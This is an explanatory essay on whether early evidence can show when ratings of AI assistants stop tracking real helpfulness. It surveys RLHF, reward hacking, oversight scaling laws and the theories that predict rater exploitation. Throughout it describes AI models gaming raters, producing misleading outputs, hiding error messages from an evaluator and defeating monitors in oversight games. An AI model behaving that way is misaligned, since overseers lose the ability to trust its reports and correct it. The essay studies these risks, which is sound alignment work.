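# Whether evidence gathered before AI models surpass their raters can show if rated and actual helpfulness will diverge

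## What it means for a model to surpass its raters

Developers build AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in two broad stages. They first train a language model to predict text from a very large body of writing, then adjust it so that people find its answers useful. Much of that adjustment uses ratings. A person or another model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. This method depends on the scores tracking the quality of the answers. The scores may stop tracking quality once the model is better at a task than whoever rates it, and researchers disagree about whether anything they can measure before that point shows what will happen afterward.

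*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) recounts that ratings came into use because nobody could write a formula for a helpful reply, while people can often recognise one. The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns that recognition into a training signal. People read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. The reward model can then score answers that no person will ever read. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make the higher-scoring kind more likely. Too much of this training can produce nonsense that the reward model happens to score highly. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the usual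 remedy, a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the model it started as.

A model can also do the rating instead of a person. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one Google model read another's solutions to mathematics problems and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. Six favourable votes gave the model being trained a reward of 0.75. Developers can train without a rater where an exact check exists, such as a known answer or a set of tests for a program. Creative writing and open-ended questions have no such check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scores of reward models and model judges on these tasks remain proxies for what the developers want.

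A rater is the person or model whose judgement training relies on, and a rater that is a model is called a judge. RLHF assumes that raters recognise good performance, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) counts this among the method's strong assumptions.

### Rated and actual helpfulness

In the first half of 2025, inspectors posing as taxpayers visited US tax offices and asked the staff simple questions. One was whether a newlywed whose spouse owed back taxes had a way to get their own share of a joint refund. The inspectors received full assistance on 61 visits and a wrong answer on 28 of them, according to *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance* (2026), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). The inspectors did not choose the offices at random, so the error rate can't be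 generalized to the whole service. The offices' survey card covers matters such as the professionalism of the staff and how promptly they saw the visitor. A visitor who came in because they didn't know the answer could get a wrong one quickly and courteously, and give top marks in good faith.

A language model's helpfulness can be measured in two ways. Rated helpfulness is how good an answer is according to a rater or a reward model trained on raters' judgments. Actual helpfulness is how good the answer is by a standard that the rater did not supply: a known answer, a proof checker, or a later outcome such as a letter from the tax agency.

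Fluent models make it easy to mistake an answer that seems helpful for one that is. On questions of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.08 between an answer's relevance to the question and its correctness. People do not necessarily learn to tell the difference through long use, either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed questions of science, logic and probability with an assistant that was either always right or always wrong. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation later trusted the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Those who did not get that feedback trusted the reliable assistant 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

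*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three rewards: R* is what the developers want, such as a correct answer; R^human is what people with limited time approve; and R^train is the number the policy receives in training. R^human and R^train are both rated helpfulness, and either can diverge from R*. If an answer exploits only R^train, the next person who reads it can see that it is bad and reject it, but an answer that also fools people will be accepted.

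For answers that are simply right or wrong, the arithmetic is short. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right, *f* the false approval rate (the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts) and *g* the share of right answers that the rater rejects. The rater approves a share *a*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *a*)*f* of all answers, so rated helpfulness exceeds actual helpfulness by

(1 − *a*)*f* − *ag*.

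Suppose that 70 of 100 tax answers are right, and that a rater accepts 40% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the right ones. The rater approves 63 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so the approval rate is 75%, only five points above the share that are right. The formula needs its second term, which covers right answers that are rejected, because raters who cannot follow a more capable model may mark it down when it is correct, a danger that *Deep Learning for Physicists* also raises. These rejections can hold back a model's abilities, and they can also make the overall difference smaller than the rater's mistakes would suggest.

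Rated and actual helpfulness diverge when the difference between them grows, whether over one training run or from one model to its successor. This can happen through rater exploitation, in which the policy gains ratings through the rater's errors instead of through better work. Rater exploitation doesn't require intent. If raters approve wrong answers because of their confident tone, training will make confident wrong answers more common, whether or not anything inside the policy represents the rater.

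### The claim in three steps

The argument about early evidence runs as follows:

1. Theories of rater exploitation predict divergence mainly after the policy has surpassed its rater.
2. In most fields, models have not yet reached that point.
3. Good results from present models therefore cannot tell these theories apart from rival theories on which ratings stay reliable.

The inference is valid, because an observation that two theories make equally probable gives no reason to prefer either. But the conclusion also depends on the premise that models have not yet surpassed their raters in most fields, and that could stop being true.

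The premise has been reasonable for most of the debate. Jan Leike, defending OpenAI's alignment plans in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, wrote that AI systems were not yet smarter than people and so "we're not facing the real problems yet". *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which was first circulated inside Anthropic and then published in late November 2025, placed the models of that time "still safely in the regime" where people can understand a model's behavior by reviewing it directly. That judgement is now a year old, and models have since overtaken human experts at some tasks. In any field where the premise no longer holds, neither does the third step, and results from that field may start to count as evidence for one side or the other.

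### Doing the task and judging it

Whether the premise has lapsed depends on which of two events "surpassed" refers to. The generation crossing comes when the policy does the task better than the rater could. The evaluation crossing comes when the rater can no longer reliably tell the policy's better outputs from its worse ones. In the notation above, a rater is past the evaluation crossing when *f* has risen to about 1 − *g*. The rater then accepts wrong answers about as often as right ones, so approval carries no information about whether an answer is right.

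A diner can judge a meal that they could not cook. The cook went through the generation crossing years ago, and the diner still knows a collapsed soufflé from a risen one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, make the same observation about readers who recognise Shakespeare's brilliance and could not begin to reproduce it. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* collects more cases: buyers compare phones they could not build, and spectators can see who is winning. Leike's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where a paper may take more than 1,000 hours to write and its reviewers spend about 12 hours on it between them. Separate committees still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. (Agreement is weaker than accuracy, since two committees can share a blind spot.)

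Checking an answer is usually thought to be easier than producing one because the producer has to search a vast number of possibilities, while the checker examines only one. For example, a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, is hard to find in a large network but easy to verify by following it. In an experiment in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), models that had learned to tell correct cycles from incorrect ones could not generate a single correct cycle. This is clean evidence that a model can judge answers to a task it cannot do, but the task had an exact criterion, and no policy was being trained to produce wrong routes that the judge would accept. Where quality is a matter of judgement, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes the more modest claim that choosing among outputs with an approximate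 judge raises their expected quality but does not guarantee the quality of any one output.

Raters may also be unable to judge work that they could do themselves, because they lack information about it. A diner cannot taste whether the kitchen left the chicken out overnight. Leike gives the example of nutritional supplements, which often lack the ingredients on the label. Finding out takes laboratory equipment, and buyers can only take the pills and see how they feel.

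A time limit can also leave raters unable to judge a model's answers reliably. Wen and colleagues gave experienced readers three minutes to decide whether a model had picked the right one of two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Even before any RLHF, when the model was small and had only learned to imitate human answers and arguments, the readers were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The answer key came from several people per question who had no time limit, so people could do the task but could not reliably judge the model's answers in three minutes. A developer who waited until the model read better than its raters before worrying about the ratings would have waited too long.

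A third reason a judge can fall behind is that the world has changed. Davidson and colleagues trained eight openly available models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models could recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer unprompted, which is the usual order. The researchers then rewrote the training sentences with a new answer. After this, the models gave the new answer when asked for the cure, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to check a statement. A judge like this could quote this year's tax threshold correctly and still approve a return that used last year's.

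Leike concedes that outputs built to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones, and gives the example of training code with a hidden flaw that a reviewer could find only by knowing about it in advance. Training that rewards whatever the rater accepts can push a model towards misleading outputs even if nobody planned it. A rater's accuracy on ordinary outputs is therefore an uncertain guide to their accuracy on outputs from a model trained on their ratings.

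For the claim about early evidence, the evaluation crossing matters more than the generation crossing, because ratings go wrong when raters misjudge answers, and a model can outperform a rater for a long time without the rater making more of these errors. The generation crossing is easier to measure, since it only requires giving the model and the rater the same test. The quantity to track for it is the capability gap, which is the policy's competence minus the rater's on one task and one scale. Kenton and colleagues measured generation and evaluation separately. When their judge had to solve the mathematics problems itself, it got about 67% of the held-out ones right; the policy began slightly below that and soon overtook it. They measured how well the judge told right solutions from wrong ones by correlating its verdicts with the answer key, and the judge's score on the problems does not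 determine that correlation.

### Why there is no single date

A crossing is specific to a task, a rater and the tools the rater has. Staff in US tax offices have an interactive reference tool that takes them through a series of questions to the correct answer. They must use it for tax-law questions, but TIGTA found that they did not always do so. A clerk who rates a model's tax answers with the tool open should catch errors they would miss if they relied on memory, so the evaluation crossing comes later when the clerk uses the tool.

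A model's performance also varies with how it is measured and what tools it has. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 51 tax returns with answer keys by certified accountants. GPT-6 with web search filled in 88.6% of the cells correctly but got only 66% of the returns right under strict marking. A return with a few wrong cells looks much like a perfect one, so a hurried rater would pass it. When the researchers had the model translate the tax forms into an executable program and correct the program against a separate set of worked returns, it got every return right. The test cannot show whether GPT-6 has surpassed an accountant, because the accountants' work was the answer key, but that would plainly depend on whether one counts cells or returns and on what software each side may use.

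Raters can use models to help them evaluate. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike observes that people struggle to find subtle bugs in an entire code base written by a model, but can check a particular bug much more easily once another model has pointed it out. This help can delay the evaluation crossing, perhaps by a lot. It also makes raters dependent on the assisting model, because they will probably miss the bugs it misses.

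A model may be well past the evaluation crossing for a customer skimming its tax answer on a phone, but still short of it for an accountant checking the same answer with good software and a free afternoon.

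## What theories of rater exploitation predict before and after that point

Suppose a developer trained a series of increasingly capable policies against the same unchanging rater, and after each training run measured how far rated and actual helpfulness had diverged. Theories of rater exploitation disagree about the shape of the curve that would result from plotting this divergence against capability. Four accounts cover most of the disagreement.

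On the threshold account, ratings work well until the policy reaches some level of capability near the rater's own, then fail quickly. On the gradual-gap account, every increase in the capability gap lets a few more errors past the rater, starting long before the policy is ahead. On the rater-skill account, the rater's care determines whether bad work is approved, and the policy's capability makes no difference. On the genuine-improvement account, doing the task better remains the easiest way to earn a better rating, so capable policies gain less from the rater's errors than weak ones do.

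In the table, *c* is the policy's competence and *r* is the rater's, on the same scale, so *c* − *r* is the capability gap. *D* is the divergence over a training run.

| Account | Formula | While the rater is ahead | Once the policy is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | *D* is near zero below some level *c*\* and steep above it | Almost no divergence | A sharp rise at *c*\* |
| Gradual gap | *D* = *s*(*c* − *r*), where *s* is smooth and increasing | Small, but already growing | Grows on without a break |
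| Rater skill | *D* = *k*(*r*), which falls as *r* rises | Whatever the rater's accuracy allows | The same as before |
| Genuine improvement | *D* stays low or falls as *c* rises | Small | Still small |

The threshold and genuine-improvement accounts predict nearly the same results while the rater is more capable than the model, so good early results cannot show which is correct. Developers can already test the predictions of the other two accounts.

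### A contest with no jump at equality

The mathematics of the gradual-gap account comes from chess. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a usually more capable opponent that tries to defeat it. They give each side an Elo rating, the kind of score that ranks chess players. If the opponent's rating exceeds the overseer's by *d* points, the overseer wins with probability

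1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

When the two are level, *d* is 0, the power of ten is 1, and the overseer wins 50% of games. When the overseer trails by 100 points, the power of ten is about 1.78 and the overseer wins 36%. At 200 points behind, it wins 24%. At 400 points behind, the power of ten is 10, so the overseer wins one game in eleven, or 9%. The formula is symmetrical, so an overseer that leads by 200 points wins 76% of games, and one that leads by 400 wins 91%.

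The curve is steepest where the two ratings are equal, with the overseer's win rate falling about 1.4 percentage points for every ten rating points, but it has no jump there. If oversight follows this formula, it should decline measurably well before the policy catches up. An overseer whose lead shrinks from 400 points to 200 should win 76% of games instead of 91%, and a hundred games at each lead would usually be enough to detect that drop. The gradual-gap account can therefore be tested now, with policies that are still weaker than their raters. If the win rate stayed at 91% while the lead halved, that would be strong evidence against the account.

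A developer could reasonably mistake this smooth decline for a threshold if successive models are far apart. If one policy were 400 points below the rater and the next were 400 points above it, the developer would see success fall from 91% to 9%.

In the formula, *d* is a gap in skill at the oversight game itself. To connect it with capability in general, Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a game, *E*, depends on general skill, *x*, in three stretches:

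- *E* = *E*₁ when *x* is at or below *x*₁
- *E* = *E*₁ + α(*x* − *x*₁) when *x* is between *x*₁ and *x*₂
- *E* = *E*₂ when *x* is at or above *x*₂

The slope α equals (*E*₂ − *E*₁)/(*x*₂ − *x*₁), the skill at the game that each point of general skill adds. The lower plateau covers players who lack the minimum skill needed to play at all, such as a toddler at chess. The upper plateau covers games that players can master completely, such as tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw. In a simple counting game, programs written by weaker and stronger language models showed both plateaus with a slope between them.

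A plateau can make the smooth formula behave somewhat like a threshold. In an invented example, a rater's skill at spotting bad work is 1,400. A policy's skill at getting bad work past raters stays at 1,000 until its general skill reaches 1,200, then rises by two points for each further point of general skill. The rater wins 91% of the time against every policy with general skill up to 1,200. That rate falls to 76% at 1,300, 50% at 1,400, 24% at 1,500 and 9% at 1,600. A developer whose best policy was at 1,200 would have a long, reassuring record of raters winning 91% of the time, with no sign that the rate was about to fall.

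Even here, the curve bends at 1,200 rather than jumping, and it bends before the policy reaches the rater's level. The bend occurs where the policy first becomes able to mislead. The model doesn't tie that point to the rater's ability, so the formula gives a threshold only if a plateau or some other mechanism supplies one.

Engels and colleagues ran four oversight games between language models: Mafia, a party game of hidden roles; Debate; Backdoor Code, an audit of computer programs; and Wargames, a simulated contest between an AI system and its monitor. They used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed through a chain in which each trusted model vouches for a stronger one and every step must succeed. With the best number of steps, and a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general skill, the estimated success rate was 13.5% in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0%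 in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is less reassuring than it looks because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The Wargames figure is close to the 9% above only by coincidence, since a 400-point gap in general skill is not equivalent to a 400-point gap in skill at the game.

These estimates provide no evidence about thresholds, because the calculation assumed straight lines with no plateaus. The slopes are more informative. In Debate and Wargames, stronger overseers did better but stronger opponents hardly did. If the same held for a fixed rater and an improving policy, the rater's success would barely change, matching the flat line that the rater-skill account predicts. In Backdoor Code, the opponents' slope was steeper than the overseers', so a fixed rater's success would fall steadily. The right account may therefore differ between tasks.

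The games also differ from training on ratings, because the opponents were instructed to win but were not trained against the overseer. The measure of general skill came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Since those votes are themselves ratings, this measure will also be inaccurate if rated and actual helpfulness diverge among the strongest models.

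### A tipping point in the training signal

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a sharper break from the dynamics of training. It considers GRPO, a common algorithm that scores several answers to the same question and reinforces those that beat the group's average. Let *p* be the share of the policy's answers that are wrong. Under an unreliable rater, *p* changes at the rate

−η (*J*/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

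where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of rewards within a group. *J* is the share of right answers that the rater accepts minus the share of wrong ones that it accepts, or 1 − *g* − *f* in the notation introduced earlier. All the other factors are positive, so the sign of *J* alone decides whether wrong answers die out or take over.

Suppose the rater rejects 10% of right answers. With a false approval rate of 85%, *J* is 0.05 and training eventually eliminates the wrong answers. At 95%, *J* is −0.05 and wrong answers eventually replace the right ones. The outcome changes at 90%, the evaluation crossing, so a gradual decline in the rater's skill can reverse the result of training. But the speed of change is proportional to *J*, so both processes are slow near the crossing. A developer who stopped after a few hundred steps might see little difference between them.

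*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) checked the reassuring half of this prediction on programming tasks whose tests pass some faulty programs. The tests were still better than chance, so *J* was positive, and wrong solutions did not become more common. Yet close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that an audit could have identified in advance. Because *J* can be positive on average but negative on particular tasks, a rater can already mislead training on some tasks even when overall results are good.

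The equation also treats *f* and *g* as constants, which is a strong assumption when the policy can drift towards wrong answers that the rater favours.

### When choosing by rating improves the work

*Rubric Curriculum RL* allows for that drift by making the judge's skill depend on what the policy currently produces. Have a policy write two answers to a request, and keep the one that the judge prefers. Compared with keeping either answer at random, the expected gain in actual quality is

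gain = μ × ν.

The first factor, μ, is the average difference in quality, |Δ|, between two answers. The second, ν, is the judge's skill above chance. It is the average of *q* − ½ over pairs, where *q* is the probability that the judge prefers the better answer and each pair is weighted in proportion to |Δ|. In symbols, μ = E|Δ| and ν = E[|Δ|(*q* − ½)] / E|Δ|.

Suppose half of a policy's stories have a quality of 0.8 and half have 0.4, for an average of 0.6. Two randomly drawn stories differ by 0.4 half the time, so μ is 0.2. If a judge picks the better story 80% of the time, ν is 0.3, and choosing the story it prefers from each pair raises the average to 0.66. Choosing at random leaves the average at 0.6, and a judge that picks the better story only 40% of the time lowers it to 0.58. If all the stories were equally good, even a perfect judge could not raise the average.

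Because of this weighting, measuring how often raters are right is not enough to show that their ratings help. Suppose nine pairs in ten differ in quality by only 0.1, and the judge gets 90% of them right. The tenth pair differs by 0.9, because one of its answers is polished and badly wrong, and the judge gets such pairs right only 10% of the time. This judge picks the better answer in 82% of all pairs, but its ν is zero, so choosing by its verdicts doesn't improve quality.

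If the reward is how often the judge prefers an answer to the policy's other answers, a small training update raises average quality by about half the step size times the same product, μν. *Rubric Curriculum RL* offers this as a mechanism, without a guarantee for full training runs, where ν can change. In one of its experiments, policies trained on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, kept improving on that criterion for 200 steps, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

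This counts against the simplest rater-skill account, since a frozen judge can become less useful as the policy changes. But the decomposition is not evidence for a threshold either, because ν can pass through zero without a jump as the judge gets worse at ranking.

A weaker claim may still be true: the judge's starting accuracy predicts the damage better than the capability gap does. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, points out that the two are hard to separate. Switching to a less accurate judge also shrinks the judge's lead over the policy. To separate them, an experiment needs judges that differ in starting accuracy but have similar leads.

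Wang trained two small policies on school mathematics and measured each judge's lead as logit(AUC) − logit(accuracy), where logit(*x*) is ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). Accuracy is the policy's share of correct solutions, and AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random correct solution above a random incorrect one. In one comparison chosen beforehand, a weaker policy faced a middling judge with a lead of 2.40, and a stronger policy faced a better judge with a lead of 1.49. The gap account predicts that the judge with the larger lead would resist exploitation for at least as long as the other. Instead, its policy exploited it 3.5 times sooner and to a greater extent.

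That favors the rater-skill account, but only where the judge is more capable than the policy. Eleven of the twelve pairings used a judge at least as large as the policy, and the judge in the twelfth solved the problems about as well as its policy did. Twelve pairings were also too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Wang notes that two sizes of policy cannot rule out the kind of sudden transition that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt described in 2022.

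### When better work stays the easiest way to good ratings

The genuine-improvement account can hold even with a poor rater, but it requires wrong answers to become rarer by a larger factor than the rater's false approval rate rises. The share of all answers that are both wrong and approved is (1 − *a*)*f*, where *a* is the share of answers that are right and *f* is the false approval rate, so this share falls whenever that condition is met.

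Suppose that a stronger policy gets 10% of answers wrong where its predecessor got 30% wrong, but its mistakes are so plausible that the false approval rate (the share of wrong answers the rater approves) doubles from 40% to 80%. Wrong answers that the rater approves still fall from 12% of all answers to 8%. Once the policy gets fewer than 12% of answers wrong, even a rater who approves every wrong answer will approve fewer of them than before.

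This argument is persuasive where answers are right or wrong and a policy can approach perfect accuracy. It is weaker for a research plan or an essay, where quality has no upper limit and one mistake that raters approve can outweigh many small improvements. The argument also depends on the policy improving. Broader training may produce that improvement, but ratings raise accuracy only while *J* is positive.

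*SpecBench* (2026) provides some support. It compared coding agents' scores on tests they could see with their scores on held-out tests of the same software. Both strong and weak models got nearly full marks on the visible tests, but the strong ones did much better on the held-out tests. The difference between the two scores therefore shrank as capability rose, though it did not reach zero even for the best models. A gradual-gap account predicts that the difference would grow as capability rises, and a pure rater-skill account predicts that it would stay the same, since every model faced the same visible tests.

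However, the study compared finished models, which may have differed in more than capability. The developers of stronger models may also have worked harder to train out shortcuts. The study measured capability with the multiple-choice exam MMLU, which it described as a coarse proxy. The result weakens the claim that exploitation always grows with capability, but it doesn't show what would happen if a developer kept training one policy against the same visible tests.

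### Does evaluation cover less as capability rises?

Threshold theorists need to explain why honest work would lose its advantage. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026; a different Wang) look for an explanation in the economics of employment. If a manager measures only part of a job, employees shift their effort towards that part. In their model of AI, an output has *N* dimensions of quality, such as accuracy and clarity, and the evaluation covers only *K* of them. The policy divides a limited budget of effort, *B*, among all *N*. A larger budget represents a more capable policy.

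The division depends on each dimension's weight in the policy's behavior. Let *w* be a dimension's true weight, *r* its weight in the evaluation, and λ the degree to which the evaluation drives behavior. A dimension that the evaluation covers then has weight λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* in the policy's behavior, and one that it doesn't cover has weight (1 − λ)*w*. Wang and Huang prove that a policy that maximizes the total under these weights will do worse, by the developer's standard, than one that uses the true weights.

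Suppose two dimensions are equally important, with *w* = 1, and only one is covered, with *r* = 1 and λ = ½. Let quality on each be the square root of the effort spent on it. The weights are then 1 for the covered dimension and ½ for the other, so the policy spends 80% of its effort on the covered dimension, although an even split would be best. Compared with an even split, quality on the covered dimension is 26% higher and total quality is 5% lower. Both percentages are the same for every value of *B*, so the distortion is present from the start and greater capability does not by itself produce a threshold.

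Even this result depends on an assumption about what raters see. If an evaluator gives one overall score that equals true quality, *K* is 1 by the paper's way of counting, yet a policy that maximises the score divides its effort perfectly. Effort is misdirected when scores leave out part of quality, and counting how many numbers an evaluation produces does not establish that they leave anything out.

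One of the paper's two arguments for why evaluation should cover a smaller share of dimensions over time concerns tools. A policy with *T* tools can combine them in pairs, and if every pair introduces one new way to go wrong, there are at least *T* + *T*(*T* − 1)/2 dimensions. That is 15 for five tools and 210 for twenty. Evaluators who added two checks per tool would cover at most 67% of the dimensions with five tools and 19% with twenty. The conclusion follows as long as spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. The paper gives a sensible reason to expect this: adding a tool takes little work, while checking it against every existing tool takes much more. But a policy can acquire twenty tools without having surpassed its raters. The argument also implies that the same model will do worse on unmeasured dimensions when it has more tools, which developers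 can test now.

The other argument is about capability itself. Wang and Huang assume that the number of dimensions an evaluation effectively covers never rises as *B* rises. They argue briefly that more capable policies produce more complex outputs, and that a signal of fixed size captures less of a complex output than of a simple one. They call the assumption "plausible but not undeniable", and their support for it is thin. Capable people often produce simpler work, as when a good programmer replaces a page of code with five lines. The argument also holds the rater fixed, although raters can get better tools and help from models. And the assumption allows coverage to stay constant, in which case growing capability does no extra damage.

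The threshold appears only when Wang and Huang also let the policy spend effort on making its outputs harder to evaluate. In their model, honest work has diminishing returns while the benefit of degrading the evaluation grows with *B*, so at some level *B*\* degrading the evaluation should become more rewarding than honest work. Beyond that point, more capability could even leave the developer worse off. They present both claims as conjectures because they have not shown in general that the net benefit of degrading the evaluation keeps rising with capability. The argument depends on the premise that returns from misleading the evaluator keep growing while returns from honest work shrink. That premise is close to the conclusion, and a defender of the genuine-improvement account would deny it.

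### Overestimation without a capability gap

Ratings can also go wrong when the rater is as competent as the policy but sees less. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse RLHF assuming that the policy knows the full state of its environment and the rater sees only part of it. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and judges the work by its expected value under that belief. Given unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF favours the policy whose work looks best to the rater on average.

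For any course of events, define the overestimation error as the amount by which the rater's estimate exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't. Define the underestimation error as the amount by which it falls short. On average, then,

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation.

If the truly best policy does not look best, and the best-looking policy is not truly best, then moving from the first to the second raises apparent value and lowers true value. Apparent value minus true value equals the rater's overestimation minus underestimation, so either the rater now overestimates more, or the rater underestimates less and the policy has given up some real value to bring this about. Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. An employee who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving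 no time to plan the next week's, is overjustifying.

Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. When the log the rater reads doesn't mention a package, the rater isn't sure whether the installation failed silently or the assistant never tried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an openly reported failure is worth −4, a hidden one −6 because the user discovers it later, and no attempt 0. If the rater thinks there is a 25% chance that a silent log hides a failure, the rater values that log at −1.5. The rater then rates a hidden failure above an openly reported one and overestimates its value by 4.5.

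A more suspicious rater would remove the incentive to conceal failures. In this example, silence looks worse than an honest report once the rater puts the chance of a concealed failure above two thirds. Lang and colleagues found that the policy's behavior switched exactly where their theory predicted, in small simulations with an artificial rater. The threshold is in the rater's suspicion, and the policy could be a worse programmer than the rater both below and above it. Too much suspicion can reward an assistant for filling the log with unwanted detail to prove that it did the work.

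The one exception is that apparent and true value would be equal on average if raters knew exactly which policy they were rating and reasoned perfectly about how it would behave, even if they saw nothing at all. The paper calls this case unrealistic, and in RLHF the ratings help determine what the policy becomes. Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, said in *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that even perfect reasoners can misjudge the state of the world when they lack evidence. Emmons also had in mind AI systems that see more because they compute more, as a chess engine finds lines of play that a person has no time to work out, but said the paper proves nothing precise about that case.

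A complete log would help the rater in the software example much more than greater intelligence would. So an experimenter who finds that raters overestimate a weak policy has to check what the raters could see before counting the result as evidence for the gradual-gap account.

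## Why results that fit every theory leave the question open

An observation supports one theory over another if the first theory made it more probable. The likelihood ratio measures how much. It is the probability of the observation if the first theory is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying by this ratio converts the odds that someone gave the first theory beforehand into the odds they should give it afterward:

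odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were.

The table compares the threshold account, on which ratings fail quickly near the rater's level, with the genuine-improvement account, on which they stay reliable. A "good result" is a test in which high ratings match actual helpfulness, and "the crossing" means the evaluation crossing. All the probabilities are invented for illustration. The last column shows the probability that someone initially undecided between the two accounts would give the threshold account after one such result.

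| Result | Probability on the threshold account | Probability on genuine improvement | Likelihood ratio | Threshold account afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, below the crossing | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.947 | 49% |
| Bad, below the crossing | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 67% |
| Good, above the crossing | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 17% |
| Bad, above the crossing | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 94% |

Each good result below the crossing multiplies the odds of the threshold account by 0.947, so ten independent ones multiply them by 0.58 and leave the account at about 37%. A single good result above the crossing would by itself leave it at 17%, a drop that would take about 29 good results from below the crossing.

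Good results from weaker models are therefore some evidence, because the two accounts don't make them exactly equally probable. If genuine improvement is right, a hundred independent tests below the crossing should produce about 95 good results and five bad ones, which would lower the probability of the threshold account to 16%. A hundred such tests could be about as informative as one good result above the crossing.

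The tests are hard to make independent. The threshold account might give a good result a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.95 because the threshold may be lower than people think. Someone who sees one chance in fifteen that the policy has already passed it would arrive at 0.90, because 14/15 × 0.95 + 1/15 × 0.20 = 0.90. In that case, testing one policy ten times on one task does not yield ten pieces of evidence, since the policy is past the threshold either in all ten tests or in none. Ten good results would leave the threshold account at 48%, and no number of further tests on that task would lower it. Reaching 37% would require ten good results from tests in which the threshold could lie in ten unrelated places, such as different tasks with different raters.

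### Who thinks the hard case is still ahead

Most people who argue about this are concerned with alignment, meaning whether a model pursues what its developers intend. Whether ratings keep tracking quality is part of that question.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, explains why it should matter when models surpass their raters. A person who can check a transcript of a model's work can find a fault, change the training and check again. That process fails once the work is too complicated to follow or its faults are too subtle to notice. Hubinger thought in November 2025 that this had not yet happened. People used models to help read long transcripts only because there was so much to read. The misbehavior researchers had found was also easy to recognize, since the models often wrote out their bad reasoning in plain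 words.

Hubinger does count early evidence when a theory made an early prediction, as his estimates for two risks show, though neither is about raters. At the start of 2024, he put the chance that scaling up pre-training (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment at 5–10%. Nearly two years and several generations of models later, he put it at 1–5%. Taking the midpoints, his odds fell by a factor of about 2.6, the same drop that eighteen good results below the crossing would produce in the example above. His largest worry in 2024, at 20–25%, was training models to pursue long-term goals in the world. It remained his main concern because developers had done little of that training.

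Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, similarly wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because models are not yet really superhuman and people can read and understand the models' outputs. Developers depend on this understanding when they write training data, read transcripts and judge whether a model has improved. Without it, they would be trying to raise a score on a test they could not inspect and did not fully trust.

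In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a different reason to expect trouble when models surpass their raters. He writes that training contains an unknown number of "traps" that can make a model behave badly. They seem especially likely to appear as AI goes from less powerful than humans to more powerful, when the range of things a system could do, including deceiving people and hiding its actions, grows enormously. Amodei does not think disaster is inevitable, and he criticises pessimists for treating a loose argument about incentives as proof. His claim about traps is also a loose argument, though he states it more cautiously than the pessimists state theirs.

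Even if there is a threshold, evidence about it may become more useful before anyone reaches it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares studying alignment on the models of 2023 to learning human psychology from bacteria, because those models could not deceive or cheat to any significant degree. He calls current models a gold mine by comparison. On this view, a good result from a model that could have misled its rater and did not is worth more than one from a model that could not have done so, even if both models are less capable than the rater. (Some results may now come from beyond the crossing: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes AI as surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain".)

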